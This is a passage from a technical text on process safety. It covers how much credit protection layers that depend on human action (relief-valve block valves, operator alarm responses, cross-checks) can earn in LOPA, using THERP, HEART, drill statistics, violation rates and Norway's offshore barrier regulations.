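Safety equipment often depends on procedures as well. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, explains how to account for this. The boundary of a layer takes in every device and every human action that the layer needs in order to stop the accident, and its PFD has to cover all of them. A relief valve, for example, cannot protect a vessel if someone has closed the block valve beside it. The failure probabilities therefore add up:

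PFD of the layer = PFD of the relief valve + probability of human error + PFD of other devices in the path

The human part can be large in the figures behind the CCPS committee's default of 0.1. Adding the two ranges that companies found gives totals from 0.011 to 0.06, of which closed block valves contribute 0.01 to 0.04. All of these totals exceed the 0.01 that the 2001 textbook uses for a relief valve, according to a corrected table from AIChE. The next power of ten is 0.1, which lowers the credit from 100 to 10.

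A better relief valve would not help much. If the block valve has a 0.04 chance of being closed, reducing the relief valve's PFD from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the total only from 0.05 to 0.041.

The simplest solution would be to have no block valves, and CCPS's *Temporary Isolation of Relief Devices* states that an inherently safe design would not allow them. Plants install them so that technicians can service a relief valve while the unit is running. Some sites have hundreds of relief valves, and shutting down a unit to service each one would be impractical and carry its own risks.

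A site can claim a lower PFD if its audited error rate is below 0.005, a threshold consistent with this sum. Bridges and colleagues cite an industry average of 0.0052 for a relief valve failing to open, and adding 0.005 gives about 0.01. But proving such a low error rate takes many observations. If the true rate were 0.01, an auditor who checked 100 valves would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none closed. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.005, the auditor would need about 600 independent checks without finding a closed valve.

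Audits also come too late to protect a vessel if someone left its block valve closed that morning, so Dowell calls for a cross-check as soon as anyone moves a block valve.

The alternative is hardware that makes the error difficult or impossible. A plant can install two relief valves with a three-way valve that always leaves a full path open to one of them. It can also use captive keys, which prevent operators from opening a source of pressure until the block valves on one path are open. Like position switches, both replace an administrative control with an engineered one, so the layer no longer depends on someone remembering to open a valve.

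Automatic trips have the same weakness. A technician may close the small valve that isolates a sensor, or put the trip in bypass for a test, and then forget to undo this. IEC 61511, the international standard for trips in the process industries, leaves such errors out of the PFD calculation. Dowell believes that very few existing middle-grade or high-grade trips protect better than the lowest grade, though he bases this on experience and gives no failure data.

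One way to meet the target at the tank was to fit a high-grade trip. Suppose technicians' mistakes leave the trip in bypass 1 percent of the time. The old trip's PFD is then about 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the new one's is about 0.011 instead of 0.001. Replacing the old trip lowers the accident frequency from 0.0002 to 0.00011 a year, still eleven times the target. The plant would have to reduce bypass errors before the better trip could make much difference.

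Even the wall around a tank may depend on people. If a tank leaks through an open drain valve, a large enough wall can hold everything that comes out. But if a pipeline keeps delivering to a full tank, the liquid will spill over the wall unless someone notices and stops the flow. Dowell increases the wall's PFD by the chance that nobody stops the flow in time, and warns analysts not to count on a passer-by seeing the spill. If the person who has to notice is the operator already credited with answering the alarm, the wall is not an independent layer either.

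Because procedures affect so many of the figures, several can get worse at once when a site follows its procedures less closely. Bridges and colleagues expect errors in the figures to drift in the same direction, since the same management systems control the reliability of both equipment and people. If slipping standards at the tank double the control loop's failure rate and the PFDs of the operator and the trip, the accident frequency rises eightfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0008 a year.

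## Crediting an operator's response to an alarm

The operator's response to the high-level alarm at the overfilled tank was credited with a PFD of 0.1. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) describes such claims as relatively common and asks whether companies do enough to make the response succeed nine times in ten.

Some companies give operators no credit for responding to alarms. According to Bridges and Clark, one reason is that human error rates are hard to estimate and measure. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, report another, that "humans are human" and make mistakes. They reply that instruments fail too, and that an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown.

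That reply doesn't deal with the measurement problem. A technician can test a trip and expect the same hardware to behave much the same way next month, but a test of one operator reveals less about a colleague on the night shift. Most of the paper is about this problem, and it sets out five steps:

1. Choose which process limits should call for a human response, and explain why a person is the best choice.
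2. Check that the response meets the tests for an independent protection layer.
3. Write a troubleshooting guide for it.
4. Train everyone who may have to respond.
5. Validate that they succeed often enough.

### Choosing the response and checking the time

The team that reviews the plant's hazards normally makes the choice in step 1. In one of the paper's examples, several storage spheres supply liquid to a plant. When the level in one sphere runs low, operators have more than 60 minutes to switch to another, so the team lists their response as a possible layer. Before the response counts as a layer, the plant has to describe it in a troubleshooting guide and have each operator practise it once a year.

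Step 2 applies the usual tests to the alarm as well as the person. At the tank, a separate level sensor isn't enough if the alarm appears on the same control system that runs the failed level loop, because one fault could disable both the loop and the alarm. The operator must also be physically able to do the job. Bridges and Clark mention manual valves that take several operators more than an hour to close, even with a valve wrench.

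Whether an operator can respond fast enough depends on the process safety time and the maximum allowable response time (MART). The process safety time is how long the process takes to go from the alarm limit to the accident if nobody acts. The MART is the time within which the operator must diagnose the problem, correct it and get to safety. Bridges and colleagues usually want the MART to be at most half the process safety time. They also want it to exceed 10 minutes if the operator has to troubleshoot out in the plant, or 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room.

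The analyst compares the MART with the sum of three times:

- **Detection.** An alarm makes this short. If operators would find the problem only on rounds every four hours, the analyst has to allow at least four hours.
- **Decision.** The paper sets this at 5 minutes for a clear alarm in a simple process, and 10 minutes if the operator has to work out the cause. A fault that nobody has seen before earns no credit in LOPA.
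- **Action.** At least two senior operators and an engineer estimate how long the task takes.

Suppose the tank would overflow 40 minutes after the level reaches the alarm limit, which gives a MART of 20 minutes. The operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 5 to decide what to do and 8 to walk to the valve and close it. The total is 14 minutes, which is acceptable because it is within the MART. If the pipeline company later doubles its delivery rate, the tank overflows in 20 minutes and the MART falls to 10. The response no longer qualifies, although the alarm, the operator and the procedure are the same.

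### Writing the guide and training the operators

A troubleshooting guide differs from an ordinary operating procedure because its writers can rarely predict the state of the process when the alarm sounds. It lists any action the operator must take immediately, then helps the operator decide whether the alarm is real, find and fix the cause, and fix or bypass the problem. Much of the content can come from the hazard review. For instance, if the review lists an open bypass valve as a cause, the guide tells the operator to make sure the valve is tightly closed. Many companies put these guides in the control system, where operators can open them with a click.

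Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, warns that operators often won't have time to look at a procedure when the alarm sounds, so they need enough practice to make the response second nature. Initial training includes reading the guide, classroom or simulator work, and discussion of the judgements the operator may have to make.

Operators on every shift need the training, and so do the people who cover for illness and holidays. If an untrained stand-in covers one shift in ten and cannot respond, the PFD is at least 0.1, even if the regular operators never fail.

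### When 0.1 needs no further calculation

For step 5, Bridges and colleagues offer a quick screen based on expert judgement. It comes down to four questions:

1. Does the operator have less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act?
2. Does the operator have to respond without explicit criteria and instructions?
3. Does a critical or emergency response involve several people?
4. Do the actions give no feedback on whether they are working?

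If the answer to all four questions is no, the analyst may use a PFD of 0.1 without further calculation. If any answer is yes, the site must calculate or measure the PFD. The operator's response to the tank alarm passes with a MART of 20 minutes, provided that the operator has a guide and can see the level stop rising.

The screen leaves out operators' fatigue and how often they practise, yet both greatly affect the result of the paper's own calculation method. That method starts from an error probability of 0.0008, the lowest the authors consider possible, and multiplies it by factors for practice and working conditions. With one practice a year and otherwise ideal conditions, the result is about 0.022. The stress of a real alarm doubles it. Slight fatigue, which the authors treat as normal in the process industry, doubles it again to 0.088, just inside the limit of 0.1. For an operator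 who practises once in ten years, the probability would be about 0.35, too high for any credit.

Poor procedures have an even larger effect. The method multiplies the error probability by 20 if a procedure is no more than 75 percent accurate, a level the authors also describe as normal for the industry. So a response could pass the four questions and fail the calculation badly. The multipliers are estimates adapted from a method for nuclear plants, but the two results differ enough that the four questions seem to give too much credit.

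### What drills can show

The paper favors measuring the response directly. Three chemical companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, tried this with simple drills. A shift supervisor or someone similar handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. The operator failed if the response was wrong or took longer than the MART. Each drill took about 15 minutes.

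The companies ran 98 drills on 12 different responses, and nobody failed. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, and the time limits ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. Staff resisted at first but came to like the drills, partly because other operators who watched a drill also learned what to do.

How strongly a run of successes supports a PFD depends on its length. If the true PFD is p, and each drill is a fair and independent test, the chance of n successes in a row is

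(1 − p)ⁿ

If the PFD is 0.1, the chance of seeing no failures first falls below 5 percent at 29 drills, since 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. So 29 drills without a failure support a PFD below 0.1 at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a PFD below 0.01 at the same confidence takes 299 drills without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495.

Drills are also less stressful than real alarms. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the observed error rate to allow for this, so a site that wants to claim 0.1 has to show a rate below 0.05 in drills. That roughly doubles the number needed:

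| PFD claimed | Drills without a failure | With the allowance for stress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 598 |

The companies ran only 5 to 12 drills on each response. Five successes are weak evidence, because operators who fail four times in ten would still pass all five drills about 8 percent of the time. The 98 drills together support a PFD of about 0.03, or 0.06 after the allowance for stress, but only if the operators and responses at all three companies are similar enough to pool.

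Even then, the figure covers only part of the layer. The drills began when the operator received the card, so they did not test whether anyone would notice a real alarm. Logerot points out that the instrument also has to work and that nobody must have disabled or suppressed the alarm. If such faults stopped the alarm from reaching the operator 5 percent of the time, the layer's probability of failure would rise from 0.06 to about 0.11, and it would lose its credit.

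Bridges and Clark estimate how long it would take to test every operator's response to every critical alarm in a unit with 20 operators and 130 critical alarms. Testing all 2,600 combinations once a year, at 10 minutes each, would take about 430 staff-hours. That is about 22 hours per operator, or roughly 1 percent of their working time. One nuclear plant spends 60 hours a year per operator on demonstrating responses to critical alarms.

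A site can save time by testing a sample. If all the operators and responses are similar, Bridges and Clark would test 131 of the 2,600 combinations. They would reject the PFD of 0.1 if 8 or more fail, or 4 or more with the allowance for stress.

But a sample can miss a single bad response. Suppose one of the 130 alarms calls for a valve that no operator can reach in time. That affects 20 of the 2,600 combinations, and a sample of 131 would include about one of them on average. The unit would probably pass, although the true PFD for that alarm is 1. As a partial remedy, staff at the three companies suggested grouping similar responses and running one or two drills per shift to check practical matters, such as whether someone has locked the valve.

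Many plants do much less. *Analysis of Independent Protection Layers Used In Three Typical Chemical Processes* found that three plants relied heavily on administrative controls but tested, inspected and audited them less than they did their engineered controls. Gaps in published guidance may be part of the reason. According to Bridges, an early draft of the 2015 CCPS guide explained how to validate human responses, but the published version kept little of that explanation.

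### Claims of 0.01

For ordinary LOPA, Bridges and colleagues limit the credit for a human response to a PFD of 0.1. Bridges and Clark say that specialists who do a full human reliability analysis, which studies in detail how people might fail at a task, often use 0.01 if the MART exceeds 40 minutes. The plant must then bring the alarm and any controls the operator uses up to the standard of an automatic trip. Otherwise, equipment faults alone could bring the PFD to 0.01.

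The 40 minutes comes from a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants, which estimates that control room staff have a 90 percent chance of diagnosing a problem correctly within 10 minutes and a 99 percent chance within 40. The estimate assumes that there are no other alarms and that staff practise at least once a year. Nuclear control rooms also have several operators on hand, unlike many chemical plants. The estimate covers only the diagnosis, and the operator must still carry out the response.

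Bridges and Clark also reach 0.01 by calculation. In their example, a tank of monomer, a chemical that can react with itself, is overheating. A control room operator contacts a colleague in the field, who sprays the tank with water. Bridges and Clark calculate a PFD of 0.047, which they round up to 0.1. If the control room operator can start the spray directly and watch it on video, the calculated PFD drops to 0.005, and they accept 0.01.

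This is hard to reconcile with their other estimates. They expect a PFD of about 0.05 when a site has optimised every human factor, and the 2026 paper puts the lowest observed failure rate at about one in ten or slightly lower. Drill data could settle the question at a particular site, but 20 operators who each practise a response once a year would need 15 years to complete 299 drills. By then, many of the operators and much of the equipment would probably have changed.

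### Why a work group counts only once

Operator response to an alarm can be credited only once in a scenario, even if the shift is well drilled. Whatever made an operator fail the first time, such as fatigue, distraction, a faulty instruction or a gap in knowledge, may still be present the second time. A colleague may be no more reliable as a backup, because people who work together tend to trust each other's work. For this reason, Bridges and Clark include supervisors, and usually maintenance staff, in the same group as the operators.

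The rule has a large effect when an operator's error starts the accident. In the earlier example of weekly transfers, operators made 0.52 errors a year that could overfill the tank. If the alarm response has a failure probability of 0.1 and the automatic trip 0.01, the calculated accident frequency would be 0.00052 a year. But if the shift that made the error also has to respond to the alarm, the analyst must leave out the alarm response, which raises the calculated frequency to 0.0052 a year.

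Bridges and Clark allow exceptions if the second response happens far enough away or long enough afterwards, or if the alarm keeps repeating while there is still time to act. A different group can safeguard against the first group's errors if it shares no staff with the first group and has an incentive to report mistakes. Audits and near-miss reports must also show that it checks independently. The pipeline company's dispatcher might meet these conditions.

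### Batch work and start-ups

Under this rule, few human actions can count as protection layers when people control the process step by step. *Abnormal Modes of Operation* (2020) reports that at least 70 percent of major process safety incidents have occurred during start-ups, shutdowns, maintenance and other abnormal operations, although much process safety work focuses on steady operation.

*Use of Procedural Based Controls in Layer of Protection Analysis* (2008) objects that the CCPS textbook gives procedures little credit even though they are often the only available control in batch operations, start-ups and shutdowns. It proposes a checklist for judging whether a procedural control can count as an independent protection layer. Such a checklist is useful because, if every procedure earns no credit, analysts using LOPA cannot distinguish a plant that checks each dangerous step from one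 that doesn't.

Some of these checks, like the sampling before a transfer in the NRC's example, resemble protection layers. Bridges and Clark note that in a similar check of a railcar's contents before unloading, the order of the steps matters, not the response time. But a check isn't more reliable just because the plant has no other safeguard.

Bridges and colleagues recommend a different solution for errors with severe consequences, which is to install devices that prevent the error or compensate for it. They give these values for devices that prevent it:

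| Device | How it works | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Captive key | Releases the key for one valve only when another is in the right position | 0.01 |
| Position switches | Stop the process if a valve is in the wrong position | 0.1 to 0.01 |
| Instrumented permissive | Keeps a valve shut until a measurement is in the right range | 0.1 to 0.01 |
| Unique connections | Make it hard to attach a hose to the wrong pipe | 0.01 |
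| Spring-closing valve | Shuts when the operator lets go of the handle | Usually 0.1 |
| Swing elbow | Connects a movable piece of pipe to only one line at a time | 0.001 |
| Bar-code reader | Confirms that the operator visited each device in order | 1 to 0.1 |

Some of these devices are cheap, and the authors put a captive key at $500 to $1,000. However, they give no failure data for the PFDs they list, and several devices still depend on rules because someone can copy a key, bypass a switch or tie a spring-closing valve open. The authors want only one person on site to have access to the machine that makes the keys. The swing elbow earns the largest credit because one piece of pipe cannot connect to two lines at once, whatever the operator intends.

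An instrumented permissive could keep the tank's inlet valve shut unless the tank had room for the whole delivery. Suppose all 0.52 errors a year are cases of sending liquid to the wrong tank. If the permissive has its own level sensor and a PFD of 0.01, it lowers the accident frequency from 0.0052 to 0.000052 a year, which is still about five times the target. It would not help if an operator chose the right tank but forgot to stop the transfer.

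## Estimating how often people err or knowingly break a rule

Drills show how well operators respond to an alarm, but many human errors happen during ordinary work, such as calculating how much room a tank has before a transfer. A site without records of such errors has to estimate how often they happen, using human reliability analysis. The analyst describes the task, takes a base error probability for that kind of task, and adjusts it for the conditions in which people do the work.

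In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Bell and Holroyd (2009) looked closely at 35 methods and considered 17 potentially useful at major-hazard sites. These include THERP, which breaks a task into small steps, and HEART, which is quicker because it starts from a general type of task.

### THERP

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) grew out of work on nuclear weapons at Sandia, a US national laboratory. Alan Swain, one of its developers, introduced the name in 1962. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out the steps:

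1. Decide which failures of the system matter.
2. List and analyse the human actions that could contribute to them.
3. Estimate the probability of an error in each action.
4. Work out how the errors affect the system.
5. Recommend changes and recalculate.

The analyst draws the actions as a tree, with one branch for success and one for error at each action, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The probability on a branch depends on what has already happened. For example, suppose a technician uses test equipment to calibrate three instruments, and has a 0.01 chance of setting it up wrongly. If that happens, the first instrument will seem to need adjusting, and the technician will adjust it. When the next one also seems wrong, the technician becomes suspicious nine times in ten and finds the mistake. Otherwise, the technician miscalibrates all three. The chance of this is 0.01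 × 0.1, or 0.001.

An analyst who treated the three miscalibrations as unrelated errors, each with a probability of 0.01, would get 0.000001 for all three, which is a thousand times too low. The "nine times in ten" figure is Swain and Guttmann's judgement, not a measurement.

THERP supplies base probabilities in tables. Bridges (2010), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, reproduces one that gives the chance of omitting a step from a written procedure:

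| Use of the procedure | 10 steps or fewer | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| With check-off boxes, used correctly | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Without check-off boxes, or with boxes used incorrectly | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Procedure available but not used | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These figures assume an accurate procedure, rested staff and practice at least once a year. Bridges warns that poor control of a single factor, such as fatigue or communication, can multiply the error rate by 3 to 50.

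### HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which dates from 1985, has nine general types of task, each with its own base error probability, and a list of conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier. Being unfamiliar with a task can make an error up to 17 times as likely, time pressure up to 11 times, and boredom up to about 1.4 times. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, added distraction, with a maximum of 4, and time of day, with a maximum of 2.4. People are most reliable at about 4 p.m. and least reliable at about 3 a.m.

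The analyst judges what share of each condition's full effect applies, from 0 to 1. If m is the maximum multiplier and s is the share, then

error probability = base probability × [(m₁ − 1) × s₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × s₂ + 1] × …

Suppose an operator calculates the tank's free space at three in the morning, while the pipeline company waits to start pumping and radio calls keep interrupting. Suppose also that the base probability of an error is 0.003.

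| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share that applies | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 11 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Distraction | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Time of day | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 |

Together the three conditions multiply the error probability by 24, from 0.003 to 0.072. If every weekly transfer took place under these conditions, operators would get the free space wrong nearly four times a year. An analyst who left out the conditions would expect one error in about six years. Even if only one transfer in four took place under these conditions, there would be about one error a year, and almost nine in ten errors would come from those transfers.

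*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) found that some British fuel storage sites, in risk assessments submitted after Buncefield, took a base probability from HEART's main table without adjusting it for adverse conditions. Their error probabilities were therefore too low. Where sites applied HEART correctly, the results looked reasonable.

A correct application still depends heavily on judgement. If another analyst put the share for time pressure at 0.6 instead of 0.3, the error probability would rise from 0.072 to 0.126.

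The multipliers are uncertain too. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 original multipliers, some because new studies supported them and others because nothing new contradicted them. They recommend a factor of 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep, compounded. Bridges says that fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20. Fatigue covers more than lost sleep, but at HEART's rate a worker would have to lose more than 16 days of sleep to reach that figure.

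### The dispute over 0.001

Several of the British fuel sites claimed an error probability of 0.001 for their operators. The sites took it from an annex to IEC 61511, the standard for automatic trips, and described it as a mid-range value. HSE's human factors specialists regard 0.001 as a very low error rate that needs strong evidence. They would expect an analysis of the task, evidence of training, periodic audits of the operator doing the task, and records of past performance. Chambers and Pearson add that the annex's figures are generic and of unknown origin.

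The sites could have found the same number in THERP's table or in SPAR-H, a simplified method for nuclear plants that uses it as the normal error probability for an action (Yang and Park, 2026, *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*).

But THERP's 0.001 is the chance of omitting one step from a short checklist, used correctly in good conditions. A whole task usually has several steps. If measuring a tank's level takes five, each with an error probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one error is about 0.005. Swain and Guttmann's general figure for a single omission or wrong action is 0.003, and the start-up records that one company's operating group gave Bridges show 0.0071 errors per step. These figures support HSE's view that 0.001 is close to the best case.

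To show that its own operators are this reliable, a site would need records of 2,995 attempts without an error. That is the number required to support an error probability below 0.001 at 95 percent confidence, using the same arithmetic as for alarm drills. At one transfer a week, collecting the records would take more than 57 years.

Chambers and Pearson add that past records already include the effect of the site's training and checklists, so an analyst can't lower the recorded rate to allow for them again.

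### Tests against observed performance

Because errors are rare, the methods themselves are also hard to test. Bell and Holroyd describe an independent test by Kirwan and colleagues in 1997 of THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a proprietary nuclear method. All three were reasonably accurate, and none outperformed the others. Bell and Williams report that HEART's estimates broadly correlated with known data in several validation studies.

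A correlation shows that a method can distinguish error-prone tasks from reliable ones, but every estimate could still be ten times too low. In LOPA, a factor of ten equals the credit for a whole protection layer.

In *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) say that a valid method for analysing human reliability should predict what real crews do, explain which factors affect their performance, and give consistent results when different teams of analysts use it. They add that consistency alone is not enough, since two teachers marking an essay can agree on a grade that doesn't reflect how well the student knows the subject. They wrote the review to prepare for an international study that would compare the methods' predictions with the performance of nuclear crews in a simulator at Halden in Norway.

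Simulators are of little use for checking very low error probabilities. Yang and Park had data from 36 professional operators and 36 students, but they used the students' results because the professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. If the true error probability is 0.001 and 36 people each do the task once, there is a 96 percent chance that nobody makes an error.

Most of the methods and data also come from the nuclear industry. *Lessons learned from past accidents* (Ahmad, 2015) says that the chemical industry needs at least to validate the data before using it. Until a company has done that, HEART and THERP are more useful for finding the conditions that cause most errors than for justifying a low error probability.

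### Two operators and one in a million

At one British fuel site, an operator read the automatic tank gauge, and a second operator confirmed the reading by dipping the tank (measuring the depth of the liquid by hand). The first operator then used the confirmed level to calculate the free space and decide when to stop the transfer. The site claimed an error probability of 0.001 for each operator and multiplied the two to get 0.000001, or one in a million.

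Chambers and Pearson object that two people who work together at the same site are likely to influence each other. For instance, if the second operator already knows the gauge reading, they may expect to find the same level and not look carefully. The second operator also checks only the level, so this check won't catch a mistake the first operator then makes in the arithmetic.

THERP has formulas for such dependence. Let k be the chance that the second person would fail if the two worked independently. Yang and Park give the handbook's formulas for the chance that the second person fails when the first already has. The table applies them to the fuel site's figures, assuming one transfer a week:

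| Dependence | Chance that the second person also fails | With k = 0.001 | Chance that both fail | Average time between double failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 19,000 years |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.051 | 0.00005 | 380 years |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.14 | 0.00014 | 130 years |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 38 years |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 19 years |

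Even low dependence makes a double failure about 50 times as likely as the site claimed, and high dependence makes it 500 times as likely. If the true error probability for each operator is 0.01 and dependence is high, the chance that both fail is about 0.005, or 5,000 times the site's figure.

Under these formulas, a second check can't reduce errors by more than a factor of 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate dependence or 2 at high dependence, however careful the second person is. LOPA normally requires a layer to reduce risk at least tenfold, so a check would need low or zero dependence to earn credit.

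Swain and Guttmann use a tax return to show what lowers dependence. They assume high dependence when someone checks a column of figures by adding it up the same way again, because that person is likely to repeat a mistake. If the person adds the column in the opposite direction, Swain and Guttmann assume low dependence, but not zero, because a 3 that looks like an 8 can mislead the person both times. Similarly, an operator who dips the tank and writes down the level before seeing the gauge reading provides a better check than one who goes out to confirm a reading they already know.

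The British guidance for fuel sites allows credit for a cross-check only if a written procedure requires it, it is independent and effective, and the site keeps proper, auditable records. Many of the checks for which sites claimed credit were informal or otherwise failed these criteria.

Little data supports THERP's dependence levels. Swain and Guttmann chose values that gave believable results, and rejected a scale that put low dependence at about 0.25 because that value was too far from independence. They called their values interim, but analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

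Yang and Park tried to measure dependence by having students start up a simulated nuclear reactor. They expressed it as a percentage, with THERP's low, moderate and high levels at 5, 14 and 50 percent. Their estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 percent, which might suggest low dependence is rare.

The evidence is weak, however. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and the examples include only pairs of actions with at least one double failure. The study also looked at consecutive actions by the same person, not at one person checking another. In a newer model that the NRC published in 2021, analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

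### Breaking a rule on purpose

The calculations so far assume that people are trying to follow the procedure. A violation, unlike a slip or a mistake, is a knowing departure from a rule. Safety specialists commonly classify violations by the reason for them.

Suppose operators at the tank must compare two gauges before each transfer. The violation is routine if most of them skip the comparison, new staff learn to skip it too, and supervisors no longer object. It is situational if circumstances make the rule hard to follow, for example because one gauge is broken or the shift has too few people to read both. It is optimising if the operator gains something by breaking the rule, such as an earlier finish or relief from boredom.

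How a site can reduce errors and rule-breaking depends on their cause. If operators skip a reading because the gauge is broken, the site needs to fix the gauge, and more training won't help. But a new gauge won't change the habits of a shift that stopped looking at the old one years ago.

Most methods leave violations out. Swain and Guttmann say most uses of THERP estimate whether people will carry out required tasks correctly and in time. An analyst can list the steps a procedure requires, but can't identify everything that someone might do instead. According to Bell and Holroyd, critics also fault the early methods for neglecting context and organisational factors, which often lead people to break rules. INTENT, one of the 17 methods Bell and Holroyd considered useful, focuses on errors of intention, but they found little evidence that anyone uses it.

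HEART has a condition that comes close, a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives. Bell and Williams give the example of a quick fix that puts off dealing with the main problem, and say that nobody has studied the effect systematically.

The 0.05 in THERP's table is the chance that a person working without the procedure misses a given step. It does not measure the violation rate, which is how often people choose to work without the procedure. An analyst needs both figures. If operators ignore a long checklist on one job in five, the average chance of missing a step rises from 0.003 to about 0.012.

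Violations can also defeat several checks at once. Suppose an analyst gives each of three required checks a failure probability of 0.01 and multiplies them to get one in a million. An operator in a hurry might make a single decision to tick all three boxes without looking, so Bridges treats skipping several steps as no less likely than making a single mistake. If operators skip all three checks on 2 percent of jobs, the true failure probability is at least 0.02.

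Field counts can include violations without identifying them. The companies that found 1 to 4 percent of block valves wrongly closed couldn't tell from the count whether someone had forgotten to open a valve or had chosen to leave it closed. Unannounced inspections can detect both errors and violations, but drills are likely to miss violations because an operator is unlikely to take a shortcut while a supervisor is timing the response.

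Workers who follow the rules for hours may still commit a fatal violation. Ahmad describes a refinery accident in 2002 in which contractors spent several hours unloading catalyst from a reactor, with suitable protection against the highly toxic atmosphere. At the end of the day, one worker disobeyed the order to stop work and entered the reactor without protection or supervision. He collapsed, two others went in to help him, and all three died.

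The reason for the violation is unclear, but Ahmad thinks the workers probably didn't know how dangerous the vessel was. If so, better information might have saved them. The two who followed were trying to rescue a colleague, a motive that has little to do with how well people follow rules during normal work.

### Why no fixed PFD describes a violation rate

Suppose people deliberately skip a check on a share v of occasions, and miss the problem with probability e when they do check. The chance that the check fails is

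v + (1 − v) × e

If people make an error in 1 percent of the checks they do (e = 0.01), the check fails about 3 percent of the time when they skip it on 2 percent of occasions (v = 0.02), and about 31 percent of the time when they skip it on 30 percent (v = 0.30). Better training in how to do the check may lower e, but the failure probability can't fall below v.

The value of v can change while the rule stays the same. The US Office of Technology Assessment observed that people tend to use respirators properly while someone is watching, which suggests that v may rise on a night shift with no supervisor. It may also rise if the plant moves a gauge so that a two-minute check now takes fifteen, or if a manager starts asking why transfers are late.

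Experience can also make operators more likely to skip a check. If one transfer in a hundred has a dangerous error, an operator who skips every check will see about 99 transfers go well for each one that needed checking. Other safeguards may stop that error before it causes harm, so the operator has little reason to think the check matters.

A relief valve's reliability can also change, for instance if maintenance lapses, but a delivery running behind schedule doesn't make the valve less likely to open.

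Production pressure can also make the check both more necessary and less likely to be done. Suppose one transfer in ten is rushed, and operators skip the check on half of the rushed transfers but only 2 percent of the others. The check then fails on about 8 percent of all transfers, which seems to support a PFD of 0.1. But people in a hurry are also more likely to choose the wrong tank or miscalculate the free space. If half of all dangerous errors happen during rushed transfers, the check fails in about 27 percent of the cases where it is needed. That is too often to give the check any credit, even though the average over all transfers was accurate.

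Chambers and Pearson point out that operators' reliability varies from hour to hour and from person to person, so a long-term average error rate may be a poor guide to the short term.

A site can still measure how often people follow a rule, but the result applies only to the conditions at the time. To use the result in LOPA, an analyst should include rushed jobs and night shifts in the sample and give most weight to the conditions in which accidents are likely to start. The site should repeat the measurement whenever staffing, workload or equipment changes.

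### People who intend harm

The operators in these examples want the transfer to go well. An operator who skips a gauge comparison to save time will still stop the pumps when the high-level alarm sounds, and has no reason to interfere with the automatic trip. The other layers are therefore about as likely as usual to prevent an accident.

Someone who wants the tank to overflow might silence the alarm, bypass the trip and wait for a night when nobody is nearby. If the alarm response and the trip fail independently, with PFDs of 0.1 and 0.01, both will fail together once in a thousand demands. But they may fail every time against a person who can disable both, and that person can also learn from a failed attempt and try again.

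Checks that work well against honest mistakes may not catch deliberate deception. In Swain and Guttmann's tax example, a firm prepares a return from the customer's own records. If those records are false but believable, the firm can't tell, however carefully it does the calculations.

An analyst can't use the rate of well-meaning violations to estimate the risk from sabotage. For example, a sign that gives a tank's maximum level may help an operator who wants to do the job properly avoid an overflow, but a saboteur could use it to learn what level to exceed.

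## Setting performance requirements for human and organisational barriers offshore in Norway

In LOPA, analysts give no credit to a safeguard that depends on people if they can't support a number for how often those people fail or break a rule. Norway's offshore rules instead treat the people who respond to an emergency, and their actions, as parts of a barrier. Companies must set checkable requirements for each part.

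The regulator is Havtil, known until 2024 as the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA). Section 5 of the Management Regulations requires companies to have barriers that can detect dangerous conditions, make an accident less likely to start or develop, and limit harm. The current text, Havtil's *§ 5 Barriers*, dates from 1 January 2015. Staff must know "what performance requirements have been defined" for the technical, operational or organisational elements "necessary for the individual barrier to be effective". They must also know "which barriers and barrier elements are not functioning or have been impaired", and the company must repair these or compensate for them.

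PSA's memorandum *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) explains the scheme without adding legal requirements. PSA rewrote an earlier version because it found in audits that companies concentrated on equipment and had identified little of the human contribution.

### Functions, elements and influences

A barrier function is the job that a barrier does, such as lowering the pressure in a leaking pipe. Three kinds of barrier element carry it out:

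- **Technical elements** are equipment and systems.
- **Organisational elements** are people with defined roles and specific competence.
- **Operational elements** are the actions those people must take.

PSA summarises this as "who does what with which equipment". "Organisational element" has a narrow meaning here that includes the control room operator on shift but not the company's training department.

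Performance-influencing factors are conditions that affect how well the barrier elements work, such as fatigue, lighting, noise, maintenance and the quality of procedures. HEART turns conditions like these into multipliers for an error probability. PSA asks companies only to identify the important ones, keep them under control, and know when a barrier can't be expected to work, such as when bad weather prevents the crew from launching a rescue boat.

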